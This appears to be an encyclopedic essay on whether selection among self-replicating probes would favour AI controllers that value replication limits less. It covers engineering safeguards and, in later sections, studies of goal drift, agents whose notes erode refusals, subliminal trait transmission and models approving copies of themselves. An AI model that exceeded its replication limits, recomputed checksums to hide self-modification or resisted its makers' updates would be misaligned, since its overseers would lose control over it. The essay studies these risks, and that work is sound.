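# Natural selection among self-replicating space probes whose controllers value replication limits differently

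## What is the worry about selection among self-replicating probes?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can build working copies of itself from material it finds, such as the ore and gas of another planetary system. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in theory how a machine could reproduce. The idea appeals because a civilisation would need to build only the first probe or two, and the probes would make the rest. Nobody has built one. According to Taylor and Dorin's survey *More Recent Developments*, existing physical replicators can copy themselves only in rather specialised surroundings. The engineer Alex Ellery leads work on a replicator for use on the Moon. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) reported 3D-printed electric motors for it but no active computing hardware yet.

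Each probe would carry a controller, the AI system that runs the probe and decides whether and when it replicates. Unchecked copying could use up a lot of matter that others might want, so designers would probably impose a replication limit, which could cap the copies made by each probe, the number of generations, or the number of probes in a region or in the whole population. The worry is that controllers might differ slightly in how much they value the limit (how heavily they weigh it in their decisions) and might pass that difference on to the probes they build. Controllers that valued the limit less would make more copies. After enough generations, most probes would descend from them, and the limit would no longer restrain copying, even though no controller had planned this.

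### A probe that builds its own factory

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) gives the most detailed early picture of how a probe might copy itself. The probe goes into orbit around a small moon of a gas giant and lands a package of about 443 tons, called SEED. SEED's robots mine and refine the moon's ore and first use the products to make more machinery like themselves, so the factory grows by about 1.3 per cent a year and weighs some 346,000 tons after 500 years. The factory then spends another 500 years building a single new probe of nearly eleven million tons, ten million of which are fusion fuel from the gas giant's atmosphere. Freitas calculated that SEED's original machines would need 390,000 years to build the probe directly.

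Computers run all of this, choosing the moon, scheduling production and dealing with emergencies. Freitas scaled them up from the computer of Project Daedalus, a British design study for an uncrewed starship. That computer was meant to be capable of "varying the operational goals embedded in its own software", so a controller with adjustable goals was part of the idea almost from the start.

Such a controller would have choices to make about copying, including when to stop growing the plant and start building probes. With the same seed and moon, letting the plant grow for a second 500 years before building any probes would raise output from one probe every 500 years to three every two years. After a third 500 years, the plant could turn the entire moon into probes in 33 years.

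A lineage is a probe and all its descendants. The controllers in a limit-keeping lineage value the replication limit enough to obey it, while those in a limit-breaking lineage replicate past it. As in biology, fitness is the expected number of surviving copies a probe leaves, so a probe that launches ten copies too defective to survive has a fitness of zero.

A limit on replication can be enforced externally or through the controller's goals. External enforcement relies on a counter, a key or a missing part, whatever the controller wants. Ellery proposes a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten at each cell division until the cell stops dividing; a probe that had used up its count could make no more copies. Ellery and Eiben, in *To evolve or not to evolve* (2019), had earlier suggested kill switches that would cut lunar machines off from a central supply of materials,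 but Ellery concedes that these would be no use against a probe at another star. Under goal-level enforcement, the limit holds because the controller wants it to. A controller with a working factory, plenty of ore and no lock on either would decline to build another probe because it valued the limit more than the extra copy. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, relies on something close to this when he suggests that a sufficiently intelligent probe would recognise when one of its offspring was harmfully abnormal. Differences in what controllers want directly affect a goal-level limit, but they affect a counter only if some controller finds a way around it or the counter itself fails. Ellery finds that counters are vulnerable to runaway replication like that of cancer.

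### Selection without a wish to evolve

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, give the standard conditions for evolution by natural selection. Replicators must multiply, their offspring must resemble them (heredity), and copying must sometimes introduce differences that later generations inherit (variability). If these differences affect how well replicators survive or how many offspring they have, the population evolves. Replicators that never vary cannot evolve, so Freitas and Merkle advise designers to suppress variation above all.

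These conditions don't require replicators to have a purpose. In Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990, short computer programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory, with occasional errors, and competed for space and processor time. The programs couldn't want anything, but as Taylor and Dorin recount, faster self-copiers evolved, and so did parasites that used their neighbours' code to reproduce.

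The arithmetic is the same for probes. Suppose each probe in one lineage leaves two surviving copies before wearing out, and each probe in another leaves three. If each lineage starts with one probe, after ten generations the first has 1,024 members and the second has 59,049, or 98 per cent of the total. This can happen without any controller aiming for it, since each one in the larger lineage might regard its third copy as a harmless exception.

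### Tipler, his critics and the mutant probe

The idea that probes might exceed their replication limits came out of a debate about extraterrestrials. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) recounts Michael Hart's argument that if even one civilisation had decided to send out probes, they should have reached every star by now. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler added self-replication to this argument. He argued that any species that pursued interstellar communication would eventually build a self-replicating machine, and that its probes could explore or colonise the Galaxy in less than 300 million years, a figure quoted in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*. Since we see no probes, he concluded that no such species exist. Freitas and Merkle point out that writers often wrongly credit Tipler with the whole idea,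 although Freitas's engineering study came first.

Tipler repeated the case in a magazine comment in April 1981, and readers replied the following March in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. In the most relevant letter, Gregory Benford of the University of California, Irvine, wrote that no template can guarantee faithful reproduction and that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines, which "could malfunction and change their motivations". They might compete with their makers for raw materials, or return home to destroy them. He concluded that a prudent society would keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs (roughly a thousand light-years), in effect limiting replication by region. Three correspondents named Nadj warned that the instruction not to attack their own kind would decay, and the machines would start to cannibalise one another for parts. A Science Frontiers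 digest of the exchange, *Don't build von Neumann machines* (1982), highlighted the suggestion that radiation might change the machines' objectives as well as their behaviour.

In Wiley's account, Carl Sagan and William Newman feared in 1983 a mutation that would both permit and motivate probes to exceed any reasonable limit on reproduction, until the probes had converted all the matter in the Galaxy into more of themselves. They concluded that no wise civilisation would take that risk, so the absence of probes is not evidence that civilisations are absent. The scale of the catastrophe depended partly on their assumed replication rate, which Centauri Dreams notes was much higher than Tipler's.

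Tipler had already answered this worry in the 1980 paper they were replying to. Wiley reports that Tipler accepted the danger of mutation but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan for it and build in restrictions that stop faulty copies from reproducing. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. This is a number computed from the stored program, which no longer matches if the program has changed. Error-correcting codes can repair such changes as well as detect them. Wiley also compares the probes with the human body, which goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime as there would be replications in a mission to every star, often without a single malignancy. This comparison is reassuring only if a probe's replication is no more likely to go wrong than a cell's division, and Wiley gives no error rate for a factory that runs for centuries.

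Both sides were arguing about a single disastrous mutant. Selection had come up separately. Freitas wrote in 1980 that natural selection might act on imperfect copies, but he did not apply this to the machines' goals. Benford wrote about machines whose motives changed, but he did not say that some motives would out-reproduce others. Together, these ideas raise a different worry, that small differences in motive would be enough for selection to act on, even if no probe ever went berserk.

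### The argument in five premises

The conclusion is that limit-breaking lineages come to make up most of the population. It depends on all five of the following.

1. Controllers vary in how much they value the limit. Something has to make them differ, and in a rather particular way. Most damage to a controller's program would presumably cripple it, and Freitas thought beneficial mutations highly unlikely in a design already optimised for reproduction. The change has to leave a competent controller that gives the cap a little less weight. Radiation is one possible source, and a controller's own revisions to its program are another. The cause need not even lie in the program: Freitas and Merkle pass on the observation that a robot arm with a construction error might build arms with the same error from a perfectly good blueprint. Whether a hardware fault could shift a controller's priorities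 in some comparable way, nobody knows.

2. The variation is inherited. A parent's altered priorities have to reach the controllers of its offspring, and this depends heavily on the design. In Freitas's scheme each new probe gets its stored instructions from read-only memory units that the seed brought with it, and the computers that have been running the factory are not the source. If the same held for priorities, a controller that drifted over a thousand years of work would still launch offspring with the original ones, unless the memory units had changed too or the controller had interfered with the copying. A probe that copied its controller's current state would pass on every drift.

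3. The variation changes the number of copies made. Valuing comes in degrees, but obedience may not. Two controllers that weigh the cap differently, and both heavily enough to obey it, leave equal numbers of copies, and neither gains on the other. The cap also has to be what actually holds copying back; where ore or fuel runs out first, caring less about the cap brings no advantage. And the extra copies have to work. Freitas expected selection to favour the probes with the most accurate duplication and the most reliable inspection robots, so a lineage that bought speed with carelessness could end up with the lower fitness.

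4. There is room and time for the difference to compound. Freitas and Merkle describe crowding with the logistic equation, which in its usual form is dN/dt = R<sub>max</sub>N(1 − N/K), where N is the number of replicators, R<sub>max</sub> their unconstrained growth rate and K the number the environment can support. Far below K, each lineage grows at close to its own maximum rate and the gap between them widens. Near K, a faster lineage can gain only at the expense of others. As for time, what counts is generations, and the estimates are far apart. Ellery's editorial *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022) has probes colonising the Galaxy in 24 generations over about a million years, whereas Freitas's figures, ten million years at a thousand years per generation, leave room for about 10,000. Freitas nevertheless expected little evolution in the first waves of probes, because he thought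 significant change would take around a million generations. He based that on the mutation rate of genes, so it is mainly an estimate of how long useful new variants take to appear by accident. A difference that already exists could spread much sooner.

5. Nothing removes the faster lineages. They must not exhaust their surroundings and die out, and limit-keeping probes must not hunt them down. Predators are another possibility. Wiley describes a 2005 argument by Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand that mutant probes would start to prey on the others and so hold back the whole expansion. Wiley is not persuaded, since the prey are always moving outward at full speed and a predator has to stop to replicate just as they do. If Wiley is right, though, the same head start would protect a limit-breaking lineage at the edge of the expansion from any probe that set out to stop it.

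## Can copying be made accurate enough to keep goals from varying?

If every new controller started with exactly the same priorities as the first, selection could not favor some priorities over others, and the argument would fail at its first premise. Engineers can already copy stored programs very accurately. Defenders of self-replicating probes have relied on this since Tipler's 1980 paper, and Ellery has given the most detailed account of how a probe might copy its programs this accurately.

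### How a probe would copy and check its program

Ellery's design stores the program in magnetic core memory, a technology from the 1950s and 1960s that records each bit as the direction in which a small ring is magnetised. A copying head reads the parent's memory and writes it to an identical blank array for the offspring. Ellery chose core memory because radiation disturbs it much less than it disturbs microchips. For a program that should never change, Ellery suggests core rope memory, in which the wiring itself fixes the bits. A wire that passes through a ring stands for one, and a wire that bypasses it stands for zero. Core rope memory is reliable but bulky. At Ellery's figure of 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, a program of a billion bits would fill 400 cubic metres.

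The head may still misread a ring, or the new array may contain a bad one. The simplest protection is to keep three copies of the program, compare them bit by bit, and accept the value that at least two share. Spacecraft designers often use this method, triple modular redundancy, for systems that must not fail. A single bad copy then does no harm, but the program takes up three times the memory.

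Error-correcting codes need less redundancy. The Hamming (7,4) code adds three parity bits to every four bits of data, each recording whether the number of ones in a group of positions is odd or even. The groups overlap so that each of the seven positions belongs to a different combination of them. If the fifth bit flips, the first and third checks fail and the second passes. No other single flip produces that pattern, so the machine can find the bad bit and flip it back. The code fails if two bits in the same block flip, because the pattern then points to a third bit that was correct.

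Stronger codes can repair more damage. The Reed-Solomon code that spacecraft use for telemetry groups bits into symbols and sends 255 symbols for every 223 that carry data. It can repair up to 16 bad symbols in each block, and damage to several neighbouring bits may count as only one bad symbol. Designers can also nest one code inside another. According to *To evolve or not to evolve*, nesting takes more memory but can make the error rate arbitrarily low, and the resources needed grow only linearly while the error rate falls exponentially.

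A checksum can stop a faulty copy from ever running, though it doesn't repair the errors. In the version Freitas and Merkle describe, the checksum works as an activation key. If the finished copy's checksum doesn't match the original's, construction halts, or the new machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. With a 64-bit checksum, a randomly altered program would pass about once in 18 billion billion tries.

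### Ellery and Eiben's plan to prevent evolution

Ellery and Eiben wanted to use these methods to make their lunar machines incapable of evolving. Each machine would carry perhaps five copies of its program, as the Space Shuttle carried five computers, and would use several layers of error-correcting code. The controller's neural network would have fixed weights (the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the next), so it could not learn while in service. The controller could receive messages but not send them to other machines, so the machines could not pool their computing power.

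Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, applies much of this to interstellar probes. The controller would be read-only, and the probe would hold several copies of its program and require a set number of them to agree. Ellery argues that a probe could exceed its programming only if it could inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs, and that these abilities would be fairly easy to withhold. But Ellery also calls full autonomy essential and accepts that adapting to unfamiliar star systems implies a capacity to learn or evolve. A controller that cannot learn is easy to copy faithfully but may be poorly suited to such systems. If the controller can learn, it may change its priorities on purpose and could then compute a new checksum to match the altered program.

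The hardware poses a smaller difficulty. Ellery and Eiben planned to print their neural networks as analogue circuits. They thought vacuum tubes were the only active electronics that could easily be made from lunar materials, and digital computers built from vacuum tubes would be enormous. No two printed circuits come out quite the same, so each needs its weights adjusted after manufacture. Ellery and Eiben call this a quandary because it conflicts with their ban on learning. If how much a controller values the replication limit depends on those weights, two controllers built from identical programs could value it slightly differently.

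Ellery's own papers differ on how much the scheme would achieve. The 2022 paper says that error correction can effectively halt evolution. The 2019 paper calls some divergence in a growing population inevitable and offers, as one interpretation, that "we have slowed evolution rather than halted it". Which description fits better depends on how many copies the probes make.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

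Let m be the escape rate per replication, meaning the chance that a single act of copying produces a heritable change that makes a controller break the limit. The chance that one replication goes without an escape is 1 − m. If replications are independent, the chance that R of them all do is (1 − m)<sup>R</sup>, which for small m is very nearly exp(−mR). So

P(at least one escape) ≈ 1 − exp(−mR).

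Wiley estimates R at about 10<sup>11</sup> for a mission to the whole Galaxy, or roughly one replication per star. At that value, the result is very sensitive to m.

| Escape rate m | Expected escapes in 10<sup>11</sup> replications | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−10</sup> | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10<sup>−11</sup> | 1 | 63% |
| 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10<sup>−13</sup> | 0.01 | 1% |

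To keep the risk at 1 per cent, m must therefore be about 10<sup>−13</sup>, or one escape in ten trillion copies. This assumes that the probes stop copying themselves once they have reached every star. If each one wore out and needed replacing 10,000 times, R would be 10<sup>15</sup> and m would have to be 10<sup>−17</sup>. However, a lineage that escaped might break down or run out of ore before it spread far.

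Ellery and Eiben set their target per bit, which is a different quantity. They say that space systems routinely achieve one error in 10<sup>9</sup> bits, and they want one in 10<sup>15</sup> because they allow for up to a million machines. Suppose the program is a billion bits long. At the routine rate, the average copy would contain one error. At their target rate, one copy in a million would contain an error, or 100,000 faulty copies in 10<sup>11</sup> replications. Without any further check, m would fall to 10<sup>−13</sup> only if no more than one in ten million of those faulty copies produced a working probe that broke the limit. That may well be true, since most faults would do nothing or stop the probe from working, but nobody has measured it. A checksum would also catch nearly all the faulty copies.

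Voting among three copies seems to reach the required figure easily. Suppose each copy has a chance p = 10<sup>−7</sup> of carrying a dangerous error. The vote fails only if at least two copies are bad, which has a probability of 3p<sup>2</sup> − 2p<sup>3</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. Over the whole Galaxy, that gives a 0.3 per cent chance of an escape. The true figure should be lower still, because two bad copies would usually have errors in different places, and a bit-by-bit vote would repair both.

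All of this depends on the copies failing independently. If a fraction β of the failures in any one copy come from a cause that damages the others in the same way, the error rate after voting is roughly βp + 3p<sup>2</sup>. If β is just 1 per cent, the first term is 10<sup>−9</sup>, more than 30,000 times the figure for independent failures, and the expected number of escapes over the mission is about a hundred. Adding more copies would hardly help, because even five would reduce only the independent part, to about 10<sup>−20</sup>, and leave the shared part at 10<sup>−9</sup>. Three copies would meet the 1 per cent target only if shared causes accounted for fewer than about one failure in 1.4 million.

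A shared cause could be a worn copying head that misreads all three copies in the same place, or a failure of the voting circuit. A mistake in the original program would pass every check, because every copy would contain it. Engineers on Earth reduce such risks by buying parts from different suppliers, but a probe must make its own. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) compares this problem to DNA repair, in which enzymes maintain a genome that includes their own genes. According to Ellery, mutations that disable certain repair genes raise a cell's mutation rate by two or three orders of magnitude. A comparable fault in a probe's checking equipment would leave its descendants with a much higher m than their designers had calculated.

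Wiley's example of computer memory has a similar weakness. The charge that stores each bit in a computer's main memory leaks away and has to be restored many times a second, yet Wiley calls the worldwide rate of uncorrected errors negligible. This is good evidence that machines can preserve data almost perfectly, but weaker evidence about a probe, because people build the memory chips and the factories that make them, and replace the chips that go bad.

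### Machines that break instead of evolving

A low error rate matters less if almost every error is fatal. Freitas and Merkle argue that designers should aim for this, drawing on reasoning from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* quotes Drexler's summary that an evolving system must tolerate small, uncoordinated changes to its structure and still compete after each one. Living things can do this because their ancestors had to, but a designed machine need not, since an engineer can change many parts at once and discard the intermediate versions on paper. If one gear in a gearbox grows by a tenth, the gearbox jams. A larger gearbox might work, but only if every other gear changed too, and random errors would almost never produce that combination. Drexler concluded, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, that building a machine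 able to evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal."

Freitas and Merkle also cite the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observes that human designers tend to skip over large areas of possible designs, whereas evolution reaches its designs through a series of small changes, each of which worked. A random error in a human design is therefore unlikely to produce another working design, let alone a better one. Yudkowsky suggests checking the errors a replicator is likely to suffer to confirm that none produces a viable variant.

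How a machine stores its description of itself also affects how readily it can evolve. Von Neumann, who wanted machines that could evolve, recommended storing the steps for building the machine instead of a blueprint of its parts and how they fit together. A change to an early step can then alter the whole machine in a coordinated way, while a change to a late step makes a small adjustment. Freitas and Merkle recommend that a safe replicator use a blueprint instead. They also recommend removing the ability to build arbitrary machines, which von Neumann included so that his machines could become more complex.

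Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* raises an objection to relying on brittle hardware. Evolution acts on the stored description of a machine, so brittleness depends on whether a small change to that description can produce another working machine. In a full blueprint, replacing quarter-inch pipe with half-inch pipe might take ten changes, because the valves, fittings and supports would all have to match. In a highly compressed description, changing one bit might alter all of these parts at once. This supports the preference for blueprints, but it also means that a design's brittleness depends on how much its designers have compressed the description.

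Drexler's argument works best for parts that must fit one another, such as pipes, and a controller's regard for the replication limit may not be like that. If it depends on a number, or on many numbers in a neural network, making some of them slightly smaller could leave a controller that runs the factory exactly as before but occasionally builds more probes than the limit allows. Neural networks often keep working after small changes to their weights. This tolerance is useful in an engineering component, but here it could let a changed goal be passed on. A checksum can make up for this by making such changes fatal, which is why Freitas and Merkle treat it as a form of brittleness. However, it protects only the stored program, and a probe can inherit more than its program.

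### Defects that copy themselves

The example of a robot arm that passes on its own construction error comes from Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher whom Freitas and Merkle quote. Yudkowsky gives a similar example, modelled on prions, which are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. In his example, a manufacturing defect in a lever arm doesn't break the arm but reliably causes the same defect in every lever arm made with its help. The defect would then pass from parent to offspring even though the program had not changed. Freitas and Merkle quote Yudkowsky's conclusion that such information "bypasses the manufacturing instruction streams". Majority voting and checksums wouldn't detect the defect, since every copy of the program would be perfect.

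Such a defect would matter here only if it changed how much a controller values the limit, and most would not. A crooked lever arm, for example, would only make crooked parts. Ellery and Eiben's printed circuits offer one way it could happen. If a printer lays down its resistors slightly too thin, the connections in every neural network it makes could be a little too strong or too weak. If the printers it helps to build have the same fault, every controller in that lineage would start with the same small shift in its weights. Adjusting each circuit after manufacture ought to remove the shift, provided the test instruments have not drifted along with the printer. Without that correction, the controllers would inherit a bias, which could as easily favour the limit as weaken it.

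### Kowald's error catastrophe

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that hardware errors would build up until the probes could no longer reproduce. The argument starts from a problem in cell biology. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes, so a faulty ribosome may build faultier ones. In mathematical models from the 1970s, if accuracy is below a critical threshold, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until protein production collapses. Biologists call this an error catastrophe. Above the threshold, where living cells normally stay, the error rate settles at a stable level.

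A probe's factory is in the same position, because its machines cut, weld and weigh the parts of the next set of machines, and none of them does so perfectly. Kowald stresses that the damage can accumulate without a single bit changing in the probe's computers. To illustrate the effect, Kowald uses a toy model with two equations:

S(n) = q<sup>n</sup> and T(n) = k / (S(n) − S<sub>d</sub>).

S is how well a probe of generation n functions, where 1 is perfect, and S<sub>d</sub> is the value of S at which replication stops. The fraction of function that each generation keeps is q. T is the time a probe needs to replicate, and k sets the overall speed. Kowald sets S<sub>d</sub> at 0.1 and q at 0.95, so each generation loses 5 per cent of its function. The first replication takes 500 years. By generation 20 it takes about 1,600 years, and by generation 40 almost 15,000. At generation 45 the probes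 can no longer reproduce.

If each generation travels five light-years at 1% of the speed of light, the probes take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and they never get beyond 225 light-years.

The copying errors Kowald describes make probes slower and eventually sterile. A lineage that breaks its replication limit needs changes that leave its machinery intact and make the controller willing to use it more often. General wear damages the machinery, which lowers fitness. It would even crudely cap the number of generations, whatever the controllers wanted.

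The breakdown follows directly from the toy model's assumption that q is less than 1 in every generation. The model has no counterpart to the stable outcome that cells achieve. Kowald concedes that engineers could build a probe without this problem but argues that they would have no reason to. He assumes that the designers have limited resources and live at most a few thousand years, so they would care most about nearby stars and quick results. Quality checks take time and extra machinery, so the fastest design would include too few of them and fall below the critical accuracy. Designers who feared runaway replication might choose differently. Some would use better manufacturing to prevent mutations, while others might welcome a probe that was bound to wear out.

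The model also treats all probes of a generation as identical. If lineages differed in accuracy and passed the difference on, the more accurate ones would last longer, so wear could itself select for probes that copied their hardware well. With Kowald's other figures unchanged, a lineage that lost 4 per cent per generation would survive for 57 generations instead of 45. The model describes a probe's condition with a single number, which cannot show which part is failing. If the component that enforced the replication limit wore out before the furnaces and robots did, the probe could exceed the limit for a while before it broke down.

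Ellery has replied to Kowald twice. Ellery (2022) describes the catastrophe as an accumulation of mutations and argues that error-correcting codes can prevent it by making replication as faithful as necessary. This addresses errors in the program, which Kowald had explicitly set aside. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) repeats the point about codes and adds that "precision measurement and calibration" may preserve manufacturing quality over generations. This addresses the hardware, but Ellery gives no error rates for it and cites only a popular history of precision engineering.

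The second reply, though brief, has merit. Errors accumulate if each machine takes its measurements from its parent, but they need not if each generation checks itself against something that isn't copied. A probe could measure length using the wavelength of light from a given atom, which is the same at every star. Engineers have also long used imperfect tools to make better ones. For example, they can make three metal plates flat by grinding them against one another in pairs, even if none was flat at the start. Each generation would still have to build working instruments, and a fault shared by those instruments could go unnoticed.

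Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) argues that a probe needs such precision. Life can reproduce with few resources because it tolerates vast numbers of errors and failed offspring, but a probe has to build a specified machine to specified tolerances within decades. Anyone who relaxed those requirements would have "seeded a biosphere" and could not predict what it would become. A successful probe would therefore need to solve Kowald's problem, which would also remove the cap that wear would otherwise place on a lineage that breaks its replication limit.

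## What variation does self-modification add?

An error-correcting code preserves whatever the memory contains. If a controller rewrites part of its own program because it has learned something, the code protects the new version as well as it protected the old one, and every descendant may receive a perfect copy of the change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make this point about AI systems in general. Error correction guarantees that a machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but a machine that processes new data correctly can still change in ways nobody predicted.

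How much a controller values the replication limit could change in at least four ways without any copying error. The controller might learn from local experience, redesign its successors, reinterpret its goal in new circumstances, or receive an update that other probes miss. Offspring would inherit some of these changes much more easily than others. No such probes exist yet, so most of the evidence comes from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can also work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision.

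### Learning from local experience

Suppose a controller builds one more probe than the limit allows, perhaps to replace one it wrongly believes lost, and nothing bad happens. It learns that exceeding the limit is useful and seems harmless. After a few centuries of such experience, it might value the limit less.

Something similar already happens to AI agents that keep notes on their work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent spent three rounds on a standard set of software problems and wrote down strategies for later use. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before the exercise, but only 54.4 per cent when it could consult its notes. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Nobody had tried to corrupt the agent. Its weights had not changed either, so a checksum on them would not have detected the problem.

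Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied what happens when experience rewards an agent for dropping a habit. They trained a small model to use a coding tool for mathematics, then gave it easy problems on which the tool was unnecessary and used extra resources. After five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57 to 17 per cent, and its accuracy on them from 59 to 45 per cent. A replication limit resembles the tool in one respect, because obeying it has a drawback every time, while the harm it prevents may be rare or far away.

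Habits also spread by imitation. In another of Han and colleagues' experiments, eight agents could see what the others did and earned in a game where collusion was profitable only if enough agents joined in. Training against collusion reduced it at first, but it rose again within three rounds when two or four colluders were enough. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged the agents from colluding. Probes that shared their experience might similarly pick up one another's habits without building new probes.

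A goal can also lose influence during a single long task, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told each either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The agent then received news items and emails pressing it to pursue the opposite goal. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the agent's investments with those it made without pressure. When the agent was plainly instructed to maximise profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling it more forcefully to ignore everything else greatly reduced the drift.

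In the harder test, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost perfectly even after 64 steps of profit-seeking, or more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments), but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. The length of the task doesn't seem to have been the main cause, since the agents drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with equally long filler. Drift increased when the filler was examples of the agent replying in nonsense. They took this as suggestive evidence that agents continue the pattern of their own past behaviour.

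*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when those models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, many continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This result bears most directly on inheritance, because a new probe that took over its parent's log could acquire the parent's habits along with its knowledge of the local ore, even if the new probe's program were an exact copy of the original.

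The comparison has limits. The goals in the trading tests came from written instructions, and Arike and colleagues caution that goals acquired in training may behave differently. The tests also applied much more persistent pressure than most agents would face. Finally, this kind of drift depends on the log, so an offspring that started without the log would not inherit the drift.

### Redesigning successors

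A controller that designed its successors could change them far more than experience changes the controller itself, and later generations would automatically inherit the changes. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts present self-modifying systems by what they change: their prompts, their stored memories and skills, their weights, or the code that organises their work. In theory, a system could change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement, as in the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a "Gödel machine". Developers of practical systems have given up on such proofs and instead use statistical estimates or benchmark tests.

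A benchmark for probe controllers would presumably cover mining, manufacturing and navigation. A new design that gave the replication limit slightly less weight could pass every part, and would score higher than its predecessor if the benchmark counted probes built.

A parent probe might also pass on goals unintentionally. In experiments on what Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning, a "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained only on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect required the teacher and student to start from the same model or closely matched ones, as probes descended from a single design might well do.

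Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the experiment to ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained on numbers that the previous generation produced, and a filter removed any output that contained words. The first teacher always mentioned owls when asked to choose an animal. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the first generation of students and 21.1 per cent in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

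When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions that had accompanied the training, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still showed a trace of the preference. An inspector who looked only at their answers would have missed it. These figures may overstate how well a typical trait survives, because the researchers picked two of the three teachers for how much of their output passed the filter.

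Subliminal learning may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, but not when they trained the whole network. In one test, student models named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when given the same instructions as in training, and in 12.9 per cent without them. The original model named wolves in 8.9 per cent of answers.

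Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested a subtler route. Their students wrote all of their own training text, and a teacher with a history of harmful training only rated how likely it would have been to choose the same words. The students still picked up the teacher's harmful behaviour, and more strongly than students trained on text the teacher had written. A parent that only graded its successor's training might therefore pass on its own priorities. Good behaviour also spread easily, and training with a well-behaved teacher or on good examples of almost any task largely undid the damage.

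Selection can act on such traits only if they last. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, and trained each generation on the previous one's output. When every generation started from the original model, the traits mostly faded or held steady. In training on documents, they grew in only 12 of 270 trials, and the models generally became less coherent when they did. The traits grew reliably only when each generation continued from its parent's weights and the training rewarded it for answering like its parent and unlike the original model. A probe that copied its controller's current state would therefore be riskier than one that built each new controller from the original program.

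In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, and removed anything that expressed a wish or a value. They then asked each model whether to approve a complete copy of itself that would not improve performance on any task. The original models approved 15 per cent of the time, but the versions that identified with their weights approved 53 per cent. Approval for a needless copy of an unrelated system also rose, from 0 to 29 per cent, so a greater willingness to copy anything accounted for much of the change. When given control over a successor, the models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. These were choices in written scenarios, and none involved a replication limit, but they suggest that a change in how a controller describes itself could alter how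 readily it replicates, even if nobody changed its goal.

### Reinterpreting the limit

A controller that never changed could still behave differently in a new place. With a limit of ten copies, it might have to decide whether an old probe rebuilt almost entirely from new parts counts as a copy, and with a limit of one probe per star system, whether two stars orbiting each other at a great distance count as one system. Finnveden and colleagues think this kind of problem is especially hard to handle because most goals rely on other concepts, and if those concepts shift, nobody can be sure what will happen to the goal.

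Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple version. They trained 108 agents to find a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then tested them with pairs of other objects. Training on a red cross leaves open whether the goal is red things or crosses, but the agents had fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young gave each object a score and, for about 90 per cent of new pairs, could predict from the scores which object an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent could therefore behave correctly in training and still have a different goal from the one its designers intended.

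Offspring would not automatically inherit a parent's interpretation of the original goal. They would carry the goal to another star and might interpret it differently there, unless the parent had recorded its decision as a precedent for them to follow. If every controller faced the same question of interpretation and answered it the same way, the whole population might exceed the limit together, without selection.

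### Updates that reach only some probes

Suppose the makers decide that ten copies per probe is too many and broadcast an order to stop at five. A probe a thousand light-years away won't receive it for a thousand years, about one generation by Freitas's figures. Some probes will have broken receivers, and others will reject the order because they cannot confirm who sent it. The population will then contain two kinds of controller, each following the instructions it has, and those still using the old limit can make more copies. If controllers store the current limit in the program they copy, their offspring will inherit the difference, although a later broadcast might remove it.

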